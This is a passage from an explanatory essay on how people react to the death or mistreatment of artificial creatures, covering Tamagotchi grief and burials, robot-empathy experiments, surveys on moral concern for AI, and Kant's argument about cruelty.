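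After a death, the owner could reset the toy and get a new egg, but the new creature inherited nothing from the old one. Owners could not save a pet as a file, as norn breeders could, although Smithsonian Magazine reports that players learned to prolong a pet's life by taking out the batteries or by using pencil graphite to trigger a debugging signal.

### A gravestone or a pair of wings

In Japan, a dead Tamagotchi became a ghost beside a gravestone. Bandai thought Americans needed something gentler, so the American pets sprouted wings and, according to the packaging, each creature "returns to its home planet". Bandai told Lawson that the toy did not actually die. By 2014, the pet in one American model packed its bags and left, according to VICE's *Why We Were Addicted to Our Tamagotchis*.

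The wings resembled the runaway endings in Petz, but they don't seem to have softened the loss much. The distressed children in Lawson's article had the American version, and both they and their parents seem to have taken the departure for a death. Ilyssa Meren, a nine-year-old who was sick of her pet, told Lawson that she wanted it "to die".

The gravestone shown in Japan doesn't seem to have caused more alarm than the wings, either. DW's *Digital pet Tamagotchi turns 25* (2022) reports that the Japanese viewed the toy with less suspicion than the Germans, whose pets left on angels' wings. This compares public attitudes rather than how much children cried, so it is only weak evidence that the picture on the screen made little difference. With either picture, the owner had lost the pet and often knew that neglect was the reason.

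### Crying children and school bans

In the best-known warning, Andrew Cohen, a psychologist at the Dalton School in Manhattan, told Lawson that the toy created "a real sense of loss and a mourning process". He said children enjoyed looking after pets because it made them feel important, but with this one "the consequences are too high". Another psychologist, Sylvia Rimm, thought the toy hurt caring children most, but also that it could teach teenagers what having a baby was like.

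Lawson's article describes two nine-year-olds who took a death badly. Keith Glickman's mother said he "cried hysterically and went crazy", and Mia Gliedman's mother described her as extremely sad and depressed. Two others had tired of their pets. Ilyssa's had woken her at four in the morning, and Courtney Glickman, 13, had turned off the sound and did not seem at all sad when hers sprouted wings.

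Four children are too few to show how common either reaction was. Lawson's evidence is also less independent than it looks, because Keith went to the school where Cohen worked and may have been one of the children Cohen had in mind. The toy had been on sale in America for only three weeks, so most of these children were probably experiencing their first Tamagotchi death, and nobody could yet know how long the distress would last or whether a second death would hurt as much.

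Keith's teacher had banned Tamagotchis from class because the children checked them "every five seconds", so he spent an hour teaching his mother to look after his and left it with her. It died two days later. If this was the death that made him hysterical, he was crying over a pet that he had tried to protect and that adults had, in effect, taken away from him.

Most schools that banned the toy banned it because it distracted pupils. A principal in Ormond Beach, Florida, told Education Week's *Take Note* (1997) that distraction was the main problem. A school in Edgemont, New York, banned it after third graders put down their pencils during a standardized test to feed their pets. These bans probably caused some of the deaths. According to DW, German teachers collected Tamagotchis in the morning, and the creatures had died by the time the teachers gave them back. Hopkins (1997), writing for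 the website Education World, prints one child's argument that the pets should stay in school because they would die at home if busy parents forgot to feed them.

One school did give grief as its reason for banning the toys. Wolf quotes a 1997 Baltimore Sun article by Andrew Ratner, whose son's principal had sent a memo announcing the ban. Some pupils had become so despondent when a Tamagotchi died that they needed consoling, and even care from the school nurse. This is better evidence than one mother's account, because a principal sees hundreds of children and had presumably heard from the staff who consoled them. But Ratner doesn't say how many pupils were affected, and a principal who wanted to get rid of a noisy toy had some reason to mention the worst cases.

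The memo is also compatible with such grief being rare. Suppose that 200 children at a school had Tamagotchis and each child lost two in a term. If one death in a hundred sent a child to the nurse, she would get four visits, enough to prompt a memo, even though the other 396 deaths sent no one to her.

### Online memorials

Owners soon built online cemeteries where they recorded a pet's name, age and cause of death. Burials and Beyond, a blog about death and burial, reproduces some entries. Banjo's owner wrote that he had died on the toilet, and the wording suggests that the owner was not in mourning. Joe the Dinosaur died of "Accidental Resetting", and his owner regretted that such a good life had ended abruptly in a jeans pocket.

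Joe's epitaph is funny, but his owner may also have been sorry to lose him. VICE quotes a similarly ambiguous entry from the memorial section of TamaTalk, a fan forum. The writer calls a pet named Akbar a friend and brother who was there in their "darkest times", and tells him to fly with the birds in Tamagotchi heaven. VICE takes the writer to be shattered, which may be right, but the writer may instead have been enjoying the style of an obituary.

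These memorials show that some owners wanted to mark a death and expected other people to understand, but they are weak evidence of how many did. TamaTalk has about 96,000 members, though they also go there for tips on how to play, and people who join a forum about a toy are likely to be fonder of it than most owners.

### The cemetery in Cornwall

A few owners buried the toy itself. Terry Squires set aside part of his pet cemetery at Pontsmill in Cornwall, England, for electronic pets. Tech Monitor, citing the Sunday Telegraph, describes a miniature coffin, a wooden marker and a book of remembrance. Squires said he had buried Tamagotchis for owners in Switzerland, Germany, France, Canada and the United States.

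Accounts of the cemetery disagree about dates. Burials and Beyond says the cemetery began taking electronic pets in 1996, CNN reported on it in 1997, and two teenage girls buried Tamagotchis named Sid and Arty there on 17 January 1997. Wolf dates Squires's interview with CNN to 1998, and VICE also dates the cemetery to 1998.

The early dates are almost certainly wrong. Bandai released the toy in Japan only in late November 1996, and according to DW it first went on sale in Europe on 8 April 1997, in London. A girl in Cornwall might have had an imported Tamagotchi that January, but Squires could hardly have received dead ones from five other countries where shops did not yet sell them. Burials and Beyond probably has the right day but the wrong year for the girls' burial, which fits 17 January 1998 much better. Squires must have opened the section between the spring of 1997 and January 1998.

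The corrected date puts the burial after the craze had peaked. DW says the fad was over by the end of 1997. Most owners had stopped playing by then, so the girls were probably among the more devoted.

Burials and Beyond reprints the explanation that one of the girls, 14-year-old Danielle Perren, gave for her decision. She said she had been "really close to him" and knew that this sounded stupid. Her statement is among the best evidence of sincere attachment, because she made it in her own name while expecting people to laugh at her. The overseas burials are harder to judge because Squires is the only source for them and each one was good publicity for his business.

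Other burials were more theatrical. The Independent's *News of the weird* reports that about 20 people buried their pets at the opening of a Tamagotchi cemetery in Dunaszekcső, Hungary. Most were schoolchildren, but the group included three professional mourners and a man dressed as Santa Claus. In California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Off-Kilter* (1998), a mortician's daughter sold satin-lined caskets for $10.95 and tiny headstones for $8.95. Together these cost more than a Tamagotchi had at its American launch. Her funeral booklet included the advice "get on with your life" for survivors.

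### Whether a reset pet was the same pet

Danielle Perren could have pressed a switch and had another pet within minutes, but she told reporters that she didn't want to reset her Tamagotchi because "it would be like a different thing". The spokeswoman for Bandai France, by contrast, said that an owner whose pet died could just programme a new one, and that with fresh batteries "it lives forever".

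The spokeswoman was talking about the device, and Perren about the creature. On the toy's own terms Perren was right, because the new pet started as an egg that its owner had yet to raise. But very little about the old pet was unique. It ran the same program as its successor and had grown into one of a handful of standard adults. If Perren had raised a second pet in the same way, it might have looked and behaved just like the first. All she would have lacked was the particular pet she had first looked after, and people feel a similar loss when an insurer replaces a lost ring with an identical one.

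Sherry Turkle, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in *Cyborg Babies and Cy-Dough-Plasm* that over twenty years she observed and interviewed hundreds of children as they used computer programs, electronic toys and robots. The psychologist Jean Piaget had found in the 1920s and 1930s that children judged whether something was alive by its motion. Turkle (2004) says the discussion later moved "from motion to emotion". A computer has no moving parts for a child to reason about, so children treated it as a psychological machine and asked about its mind.

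Children who grew up with the first electronic toys thought of computers as rational and people as emotional, according to *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007). But by the mid-1990s some machines appeared to have feelings and needs. Turkle calls these "relational artifacts". The Tamagotchi was a very simple one, which could not talk or learn but beeped when it needed feeding.

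Turkle used the phrase "alive enough" for the way children treated these machines. Books That Slay's *Alone Together Summary and Analysis* explains that the children often knew the toys were machines, and that Turkle did not think they were simply fooled. They put the toys in a category of their own, not biologically alive but alive enough that the children cared for them. The phrase is also the title of a chapter in her 2011 book *Alone Together*. According to SuperSummary's *Alone Together*, that chapter opens in 1999 with children at an elementary school meeting Furbies, talking robot toys, and noticing that these too had needs and had to be fed.

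On this account, a child who cried over a Tamagotchi need not have believed anything false about it. "Alive enough" describes what a child was prepared to do for a toy, whereas the players who argued over Steve Grand's definition of life wanted to know what a norn was. The phrase helps explain how Perren could call her feelings stupid and bury her pet anyway. But it does not settle whether she owed the pet anything, and a child could use it about a toy that she forgot within days.

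According to the same summary, Turkle worried that children would come to expect the wrong things of relationships. A robot pet lets its owner turn it off, ignore it or reset it. At least one owner, Perren, turned down that convenience. Turkle's interviews are useful for learning what children mean by a word such as "alive", but much less useful for estimating what proportion of owners grieved, because she did not set out to draw a representative sample.

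### The rise and fall of the craze

Linda-Renée Bloch and Dafna Lemish of Tel Aviv University published an academic study of the toy, *Disposable Love: The Rise and Fall of a Virtual Pet*, in 1999. According to *The Tamagotchi Project*, the study covers the toy's relation to different cultures and to gender roles. In a passage quoted in Maize's *Not your usual toy story*, Bloch and Lemish call the Tamagotchi "a metaphor of our times" because it blurred the boundary between real relationships, in which both sides give something, and imaginary, one-sided ones.

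"One-way" describes a Tamagotchi accurately, because its owner spent time and worry on it and got only beeps and a picture of a contented creature in return. "Disposable" is less accurate for Danielle Perren, but it fits the craze as a whole, which lasted well under a year in Germany.

According to the study, the toy could also loosen gender roles. The Jerusalem Post's *Every kid wants a petting zoo at home* quotes its prediction that girls who met technology in a setting that suited them would become as interested and proficient in it as boys. Boys would get some practice in nurturing. The fad disappeared so quickly that it would have had little time to bring about these changes.

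Bloch later compared the Tamagotchi with Webkinz, plush animals with an online counterpart. She told the Jerusalem Post that attachment to Tamagotchis had seemed to her "far more intense", which she attributed to the leap of imagination needed to see something on a tiny screen as alive. This was an impression, based partly on watching her own children play with Webkinz. Neglect could also kill a Tamagotchi, but not a Webkinz pet.

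### Whether a toy should die

Many adults in 1997 thought Bandai had gone too far. The German magazine Der Spiegel, quoted by DW, warned of a "digital attack on the souls of young people". The psychologist Mark Griffiths wrote an article on counselling for owners, *Are virtual pets more demanding than the real thing?* (1997), though its subtitle puts "bereavement" in quotation marks.

Carly Kocurek, a historian of video games, thinks play can include grief and loss. She told Smithsonian Magazine that children have complicated emotional lives, and that adults sometimes forget children aren't always happy. Many children's books include a death, and few parents think a book has failed because a child cried at the end. Frieze's essay *Go to Work on an Egg* suggests that owners enjoyed feeling guilt and sorrow at a safe distance, since the creature was only virtual.

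This is a good answer to anyone who thinks toys should only make children happy, but Cohen's complaint was narrower. He thought the stakes were too high and the child had too little control. Unlike a sad book, which a reader can close at bedtime, a Tamagotchi went on needing care all through a school day. Bloch told the Jerusalem Post that children will gleefully knock down a tower they have built themselves, but don't like anyone else knocking it over by accident. Keith Glickman's loss was like the second case.

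Both views could therefore be right. A pause button would have let Keith pause his pet before school, though it would still have died eventually. Lawson reported in May 1997 that Bandai planned to add a pause button that autumn, and Maize says the company added it because of widespread complaints. The button addressed much of Cohen's objection without removing the loss that Kocurek defends.

The toy is harder to defend as preparation for real bereavement. A 1997 column in Tes, a British magazine for teachers, notes that some people recommend real pets so that children get used to death. But a hamster's death is permanent, usually comes after a year or two, and may not be the owner's fault. A Tamagotchi often died because a child had overslept, and then a new egg appeared, so a child would learn from it that death is usually the survivor's fault and can be put right in about five minutes.

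Academic writers have worried about both too much grief and too little. *Purr-ogrammed love* (Dodd, Fowler and Lottridge, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of virtual pets. Some reported real anguish, while another raised the concern that owners who could neglect a creature to death without consequences would become less responsible. The same child could go from grief to indifference. In *Burials and Beyond*, the writer remembers crying over a Giga Pet cat, a rival toy, that had died in the night. She reset it, it died again six hours later, and the deaths soon became a predictable cycle of button pushing.

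### How many owners grieved

No survey seems to have asked a fair sample of owners how they felt when a pet died. Journalists looked for stories of grief, and the Jerusalem Post's own reporter later suspected that accounts of public grief had been "perhaps slightly over-elaborated". Bandai expected to have sold 20 million Tamagotchis by March 1998, according to The Seattle Times' *Tamagotchi's Successor* (1997). A generous guess of a thousand formal burials worldwide would mean one for every 20,000 toys. But owners could grieve without holding a burial, and nobody counted the graves in back gardens.

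Many owners lost interest before their Tamagotchi died, and a large share of the pets probably went unmourned for this reason. A 21-year-old student told the Los Angeles Times in May 1997 ("The Egg That Makes You Crack") that he had lost interest in his after about two weeks. He had never named it, and a babysitter was looking after it. Dodd and colleagues note that owners grieve only if they still find the pet interesting, and that a bored owner may not notice the death.

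Some Tamagotchi deaths were deliberate. Frieze's essay contains a rumour that Japanese schoolgirls would reset a pet halfway through its life once they saw that it would not grow into the nastiest character, the one they wanted. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek, cited by Dodd and colleagues, observed that some children overfed another child's pet until it died, in order to hurt the owner. Like AntiNorn, these children relied on somebody being fond of the creature, so the bullying is some evidence that attachment was common enough to exploit.

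Other people kept a pet alive without liking it. In The Independent's *Cyberpets can school us in the limits of virtual reality*, a mother kept awake by her daughter's virtual puppy wonders how to have it put down. She also describes an academic who had promised to keep a Tamagotchi alive and so took it into a meeting. Ilyssa Meren wanted hers dead but would not kill it, so she planned to wait until it died and then not reset it.

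Owners who mourned seem to have recovered quickly. In Craccum's *Looking at the “Tamagotchi effect” and the impact of our connections*, a New Zealand student remembers sulking for perhaps half a day before hatching a new pet, while a friend needed a week. These are adults' memories of childhood, and an affectionate article about a toy tends to attract people who cared about it, but the accounts still fit the rest of the evidence better than the 1997 headlines do. Many young children probably cried briefly over a first pet, but grief that lasted more than a few days was probably rare.

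## Studies of how people react to mistreated artificial animals

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of the norn dispute, or of what players feel when they see someone else hurt a norn. The closest evidence comes from experiments with robot toys, a count of what robot dog owners wrote online, and opinion surveys. Most of it concerns objects that people could pick up.

The researchers also measured different things, which are easy to confuse. A person who is upset by a film of someone beating a robot may still be willing to hit one, and a person who refuses to hit one may still insist that nobody can wrong a machine. Players could likewise have objected to Tortured Norns for different reasons. One might have felt sick at the pictures, another might have been unable to imagine slapping a norn that hard, and a third might have thought that norns had rights. Only the third would have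 been claiming that norns have moral standing.

### Distress at watching

Pleo is a small green toy robot dinosaur that was sold by Ugobe. In 2013 Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten, who studies how people respond to robots, and her colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers watched films of a Pleo. In the friendly film people hugged and tickled it, according to Fox News' *Humans show empathy for robots*. In the violent film somebody tortured it. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that 40 volunteers took part, and that the robot purred and babbled when treated kindly but cried and made choking noises when mistreated.

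The violent film raised the volunteers' bodily arousal, which shows up as sweating, more than the friendly one did. After the violent film, they also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings and expressed concern for the robot. The bodily measurements are useful because people may find it awkward to admit that they pity a toy.

Some volunteers had spent ten minutes with a Pleo beforehand and others had never seen one, but this made no difference to how they reacted. A visitor to AntiNorn's site might likewise have been upset without ever playing Creatures. But ten minutes is far less than the hours a player spent raising a norn, so the experiment doesn't show that attachment is irrelevant.

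The main weakness is that choking sounds are unpleasant whatever makes them, so a rise in arousal could come from pity for the dinosaur or from dislike of the noise. Every volunteer also saw both films and could easily have guessed which one the researchers expected to be more upsetting.

A follow-up experiment, published in 2014, used a brain scanner and added two comparisons, a human dressed in green and a green box. Volunteers watched people treat the robot, the human and the box either kindly or violently. Kind treatment of the robot and of the human produced similar activity in parts of the brain involved in emotion, but when the treatment was violent, the volunteers seemed to feel more concern for the human. Fox News summed up the research as showing that abuse of a robot affects viewers much as abuse of a human does, which overstates this result. The researchers scanned only 14 people,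 and the comparison with the box doesn't solve the problem with the noise, because a box does not cry.

Another team later filmed the faces of 62 people as they watched either a friendly or a violent film of Pleo. The violent film produced more of the small facial movements associated with displeasure, and its viewers again reported feeling worse. This is a useful check on the first experiment because each person saw only one kind of film and few people plan such small movements.

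The viewers' distress doesn't show that they thought the robot was suffering. According to *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015), people in the first experiment reacted more strongly if they scored highly on a "fantasy" scale, which measures how readily someone identifies with characters in films and novels. Watching a Pleo may therefore have been a little like watching a sad film, which can make people cry over characters they know aren't real.

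The experiment does suggest that a victim needn't look human to upset people. Darling and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Riek and colleagues, who showed people videos of someone mistreating various robots and asked which robot they would save in an earthquake. People preferred the humanoid robots to the mechanical ones. But the robots ranged from machine-like to human-like, so the study offers little evidence about how people react to an artificial animal such as a norn or a dinosaur.

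### Reluctance to harm

In the late 1990s, Freedom Baird, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bought a Furby, the talking robot toy, and carried it around for about ten weeks. When she held it upside down, it said "Me scared", and this made her uncomfortable enough to turn it upright, even though she knew that a sensor was responsible. This gave her the idea for what she called an "emotional Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it could pass for human in conversation. A tester would ask people to hold a doll, a Furby and a live gerbil upside down, and time how long it took them to feel uncomfortable.

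The times people quote for this test come from the American radio programme Radiolab (2011), whose presenters tried it on a few children in their studio, using a hamster instead of the gerbil. Radiolab's page for the episode, *Furbidden Knowledge* (2011), gives the number of children as five but lists six names. The children held a Barbie doll upside down for about five minutes and stopped because their arms were tired. They held the hamster for eight seconds on average and the Furby for about a minute.

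The presenters concluded that the children had treated the Furby more like the hamster than like the doll. The Furby's holding time was closer to the hamster's in seconds, but slightly closer to the doll's as a ratio. The children held the Furby seven and a half times as long as the hamster, and the doll five times as long as the Furby. Neither comparison is very reliable, because the children stopped holding the doll when their arms got tired.

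The order of the test was a bigger problem, because the children held the Furby straight after a squirming hamster they had been frightened of hurting, which may have made them more careful with the toy. The hamster was also hard to hold, whatever the children felt about it. Turning the Furby upright stopped its noise, and Luisa, the only child whose turn listeners hear, asked it to be quiet and turned it over almost at once.

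Luisa's explanation, however, suggests more than irritation. She said she hadn't wanted the Furby to be scared, and that she felt guilty and like a coward because it was helpless. When one of the presenters asked whether the Furby felt fear as she did, she said yes, then no, then yes again, and finally that she wasn't sure. Another child, Daryl, reported two thoughts at once, one of them "It's a toy, for crying out loud!" The children Sherry Turkle interviewed had put such toys in a category of their own, but these children seemed undecided. They were reluctant to keep holding the Furby upside down before they had settled whether it could feel anything.

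Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal, who worked at the MIT laboratory where Baird had studied, ran a formal experiment on people's reluctance to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. Each of the 101 participants first watched one in an enclosure. The experimenter then moved the toy to a board, where a hidden magnet held it in place, handed the participant a mallet and told them to strike it. Participants had not known beforehand that they would have to do this. The researchers timed how long each person waited before striking.

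Some participants had first read a short text about the toy. One version called it Frank and described him as friendly, easily distracted, fond of red and excited since playing with some other bugs the week before. Another gave it no name or personality, describing it as an "object" that had been around the laboratory for a few months and had behaved oddly since getting out of the building. People waited an average of 5.4 seconds before hitting Frank and 6.1 seconds before hitting the "object", while those who had read nothing waited 3.5 seconds. So a story seems to have made people hesitate longer even when it didn't portray the toy as a person.

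The statistical support for this is thin. If stories had no effect, differences this large in the predicted direction would still occur between 4 and 5 per cent of the time, just under the usual 5 per cent limit. Darling and colleagues tested only whether stories made people wait longer to strike. If they had also allowed for stories making people strike sooner, both figures would have roughly doubled and exceeded the limit.

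They had also expected people to hesitate longer over a moving toy, but found no such difference overall (4.8 seconds for a moving toy and 5.1 for a still one). The effect of a story depended on whether the toy had moved:

| Average wait before striking | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Moving toy | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |
| Motionless toy | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |

The difference in the bottom row is much more convincing than the overall result, and it remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. However, the researchers chose to pool the two stories after running the experiment. The difference in the top row could easily be chance. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people disliked the insect-like movement, or that the toy moved too simply to match its story.

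This makes the experiment harder to apply to norns. Norns moved about, so they belong with the moving toys, for which a story made no clear difference. The name and terrible past that AntiNorn gave Slave might therefore not have made breeders more reluctant to hurt her. But norns also did far more than a Hexbug, and players watched them for hours. If the story made no clear difference because the toy's movements disappointed people who had read about Frank, norns might not have disappointed players in the same way.

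The participants could also have hesitated because they didn't want to break something. To check this, Darling and colleagues gave them a questionnaire on their general tendency to feel compassion for others. The more compassionate half waited 6.4 seconds on average and the less compassionate half 3.6, which makes it more likely that empathy played a part. But compassionate people may also be more careful with other people's property, and the participants filled in the questionnaire after the experiment, when having refused to hit Frank might have led some to describe themselves as more compassionate. Some of their explanations fit empathy better than a reluctance to break something. For example, one participant sympathised with Frank because they too had been at the laboratory for a few months.

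Some people may have refused to strike at all. Darling and colleagues counted a refusal as a wait one second longer than the longest they had measured. This doesn't affect their statistical tests, which use only the order of the waits, but the averages combine any refusals with ordinary pauses. Refusal is probably the more interesting reaction for the norn dispute, because a player who pauses for six seconds before slapping a norn still slaps it.

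In one of two earlier experiments by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, which Darling and colleagues summarise, people struck a robot fewer times if it had behaved intelligently. In the other, they hesitated longer before switching off an intelligent robot, especially an agreeable one. If players reacted to norns in the same way, the norns' ability to learn may have protected them to some extent. But people may have spared the more intelligent robot because they thought it was more valuable. That reason hardly applied to norns, since a player could keep a copy of one.

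### Belief in moral standing

AIBO was a robot dog made by Sony, and its owners discussed it in online forums much as players discussed norns. In *Hardware companions?*, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003) analysed 6,438 posts from three of these forums. They found that 60 per cent of the participants wrote about AIBO as though it had mental states and 59 per cent as though they had some social rapport with it. Since 75 per cent wrote about it as a piece of technology, many participants must have written about it both as a machine and as something with mental states.

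Participants seldom wrote that AIBO deserved respect, had rights or could be held responsible for what it did. *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* in The Christian Science Monitor reports that under 10 per cent wrote about rights or blame. At least six times as many owners therefore credited the dog with mental states as with moral standing. Owners can do the first without the second because "he's in a bad mood today" is a convenient way to describe what a robot is doing, and the owner needn't mean that anything feels bad to it.

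No researcher prompted the forum posts, which is an advantage but also their main weakness, because people rarely mention a moral view that nobody has challenged. Most posts by owners of real dogs probably don't mention the dogs' rights either. The norn players began arguing about moral standing after NornAbuse and AntiNorn boasted of hurting norns. If someone like them had smashed an AIBO and posted pictures to an AIBO forum, a much larger share of the posts might have mentioned moral standing. Later AIBO studies, some with children, did find people treating the robot dog as having moral standing, though the researchers thought this result was hard to interpret.

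Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people 16 video clips of violence against either a human or a robot, with the same actions in each case, and asked how morally acceptable the behaviour was. They found no significant difference between the two victims, but people judged a robot that fought back more harshly than a human who did.

This result and the AIBO result concern different questions, so they may not conflict even though they look opposite. Someone may disapprove of a man who beats a robot because of what it suggests about him, without thinking that he has wronged the robot. The reaction to fighting back also suggests this, because people who thought the robot's standing was equal to the human's should have given it the same right to defend itself. The robot in these clips must have had a roughly human body for the actions to match, so people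 might have judged violence towards an animal-like robot differently.

The most systematic evidence on stated beliefs comes from the Sentience Institute, an American group that researches attitudes towards animals and artificial beings. Since 2021 it has asked American adults, in its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, how much moral concern they have for eleven kinds of artificial being. In the first wave, video game characters scored 2.46 on a five-point scale and exact digital copies of human brains scored 3.33.

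*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that game characters came last of the eleven kinds in 2023, again at 2.46, while animal-like companion robots scored 3.10. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) analysed answers from 1,169 people and found a statistically significant gap between game characters and every other kind. Concern for animal-like robots had also risen since 2021, one of only nine significant changes among 93 comparisons.

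A norn was both a video game character and an animal-like companion, so it fits two of these categories. People gave animal-like robots about as much concern as exact digital copies of animals. A respondent who read "AI video game characters" may have thought of soldiers in a shooting game. If the question had described a small furry animal that its owner feeds and teaches to talk, the score might have been closer to 3.10.

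The same average can also come from very different sets of answers. A score of 2.46 could mean that nearly everyone felt a little concern for game characters, or that about 63 per cent of people gave the lowest answer and 37 per cent gave the highest. The second pattern would be much more like the newsgroup, where some players were horrified by AntiNorn and others couldn't see the problem.

People gave more protective answers when the questions were about sentient AIs, meaning ones that can have experiences. In the 2021 wave of the AIMS survey, 81.56 per cent agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who deliberately inflict mental or physical pain on them. AntiNorn fits that description quite well, except that the question was about AIs that can feel pain, and players disagreed about whether norns could. Someone who thought norns felt nothing could agree with the survey statement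 and still enjoy torturing them without contradiction.

Wording affects people's answers even when the question assumes sentience. According to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), 74.91 per cent of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48.25 per cent agreed that they belong in the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count. People gave animals and the environment considerably more consideration than AIs. Pauketat and colleagues also wonder how much of the opposition to torturing AIs comes from the associations of the word "torture". The same doubt applies to "norn torture", because a player who heard that phrase before seeing what AntiNorn had done had already heard it condemned.

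In the survey, owning a robot or AI device did not predict how much moral consideration someone gave to sentient AIs, but reading and watching more about robots did. This is only a correlation, and people who already care about robots may seek out stories about them. Raising a norn for weeks is also quite unlike owning a robot vacuum cleaner, so the result about ownership may not apply to norn owners.

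The most recent wave dates from November and December 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compare 1,099 people from a nationally representative sample with 1,510 from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Average concern across the kinds of AI was 2.94 in the representative sample and 2.51 on Prolific, and differences in age, income, politics and similar characteristics explained almost none of that gap. The gap of 0.43 is about two-thirds as large as the 2023 gap between animal-like robots and game characters, so where researchers find their participants can affect the results substantially. The smaller experiments in this field mostly used whoever was available.

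In the representative sample, 17 per cent thought that sentient AIs already existed, 45 per cent thought they didn't and 38 per cent weren't sure. Only 4 per cent had seen someone abuse a robot in person, and 13 per cent had seen it in a video or other visual media. Most respondents were therefore giving opinions about something they had never seen, whereas the norn players were reacting to pictures and a recording.

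A description alone can change people's reactions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of describing an AI as sentient or as autonomous, meaning able to act on its own. On average, sentience changed reactions more, although autonomy made the AI seem more threatening. The makers of Creatures had told buyers that norns were alive and had real "feelings". If these experiments carry over to norns, this publicity could have affected how players judged AntiNorn, whether or not it was true.

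### Creatures that exist only on a screen

The Furby, the Hexbug and AIBO were all physical objects. Rosenthal-von der Pütten's volunteers saw Pleo on a screen, but the film showed somebody hitting a real toy. A norn has no body outside the computer, and this may change how people react to it.

Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, tested this with a small humanoid robot called NAO. A hidden operator controlled the robot as it played sudoku with each participant and chatted about things like the weather. After about five minutes it began to twitch and stutter. Eventually it said it had a computer virus and was afraid of losing its memory if anyone repaired it. A bored-looking researcher then came in and pressed a button, and the robot introduced itself again in a different voice, as though it had never met the participant.

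For 12 people the robot was physically in the room. Another 14 saw an animated copy on a computer screen, with the same voice and movements, and 13 saw a copy that the computer had added to live video of the table. While the robot was resetting, everyone rated how strongly they felt 24 emotions, such as sympathy and distress, for a total score between 24 and 120. The average was 66 for the physical robot, 55 for the one on the screen and 56 for the one in the video. Darling and colleagues mention this experiment in their paper but report the result backwards, saying that people had more empathy for the virtual robot.

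Other results from the same paper suggest that people may have felt no empathy for the animated robot at all. Seo and colleagues also ran a version in which nothing bad happened to the physical robot, and people in that group scored 55 too. The researchers caution that they did not design the experiment to make this comparison, and that it needs a proper test.

Both findings call for caution because they probably rely on the same 12 people who saw the physical robot lose its memory. That group's average and spread of scores are exactly the same in the two comparisons. If a few of its members were unusually tender-hearted, they would have raised the physical robot's score and widened the gap with both the animated robot and the untroubled one. The animated robot also looked smaller and made no motor noise, either of which might have reduced its effect.

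An experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues, which Darling and colleagues describe, suggests the opposite. It repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which people believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks, but used a virtual character as the victim. The participants reacted as if they were shocking a real person. Their victim looked human, and they gave the shocks themselves, whereas the people in Seo and colleagues' experiment only watched someone else press a button. If doing the harm themselves explains the difference, slapping a norn could be more upsetting than looking at pictures of one that AntiNorn had slapped.

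Neither experiment used anything like a norn that its owner had raised. Participants in Seo and colleagues' study knew the robot for less than half an hour, and the researchers suggest studying what happens when people have longer to form a relationship. They advise against erasing someone's long-term companion just to see how the person reacts, because they think that would be unethical.

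## Whether cruelty is wrong if the creature feels nothing

If Steve Grand was right that norns feel nothing, nobody can wrong a norn. Any good objection to torturing norns would then have to be about people. Torturing norns might make players crueller to each other, enjoying it might be a vice, and seeing it might hurt children and other norn owners. AntiNorn's defenders could reply that it was only a game. These arguments apply differently to a player who slaps a norn to teach it, one who starves a norn in private for fun, and one who publishes the pictures.

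### Kant and the effect on people

The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people have duties only to beings who can reason, so nobody owes a dog anything. He still condemned cruelty to dogs. In his lectures on ethics, he told students that a man who shoots his faithful old dog because it can no longer work does the dog no wrong, but damages the kindness he ought to show to people. The duty to spare the dog is indirect, because the man owes it to humanity rather than to the dog. Kant cited engravings by William Hogarth in which a boy who torments animals grows up to commit murder.

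The argument is that an animal in pain behaves in many ways like a person in pain, so someone who often ignores these signs in animals gets used to ignoring them. He then finds it easier to ignore them in people, and so to hurt people. The argument doesn't seem to require that the animal feels pain, only that it shows signs of pain. According to *The Norn Torturer*, a norn cried out when its owner spanked it and looked miserable when it went without what it needed, so tormenting norns might harden a player too.

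However, Kant's man knows that his dog can suffer, while a player may be sure that a norn can't. Such a player isn't ignoring any suffering, so he might stay as tender-hearted as an actor who stabs a colleague on stage every night. But people can pity something they know is a machine, as the volunteers did when they watched films of a toy dinosaur being tortured. A player who feels that pity and keeps overriding it could become hardened. Psychologists would have to test whether this then affects how he treats people.

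Some members of alt.games.creatures made a similar case, worrying that norn torture could lead to violence against real animals. According to Creatures Wiki, they cared less about the rights of norns than about norn torture as a "cyber-substitute for animal abuse", which they feared would desensitise players. They also thought adults such as AntiNorn encouraged a violent mindset in younger visitors to their sites.

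The wiki supports this with the claim that violent criminals tend to have started by abusing animals. Even if that is true, it is little evidence of what most people who abuse animals go on to do. If a town had 100 violent criminals, half of whom hurt animals as children, and 1,000 other residents who did the same but never became violent, fewer than 5 per cent of the people who had hurt animals would be violent criminals. The word "substitute" also suggests a more hopeful possibility, that people might abuse norns instead of real animals.

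No study seems to have followed players who tortured norns, so the nearest evidence comes from research on violent video games. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 studies of more than 17,000 young people. The studies measured aggression at the start and again three months to four years later. Those who played violent games more became slightly more aggressive than their earlier behaviour predicted. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the effect was about 0.11, or 0.08 after allowing for the other influences the studies had measured.

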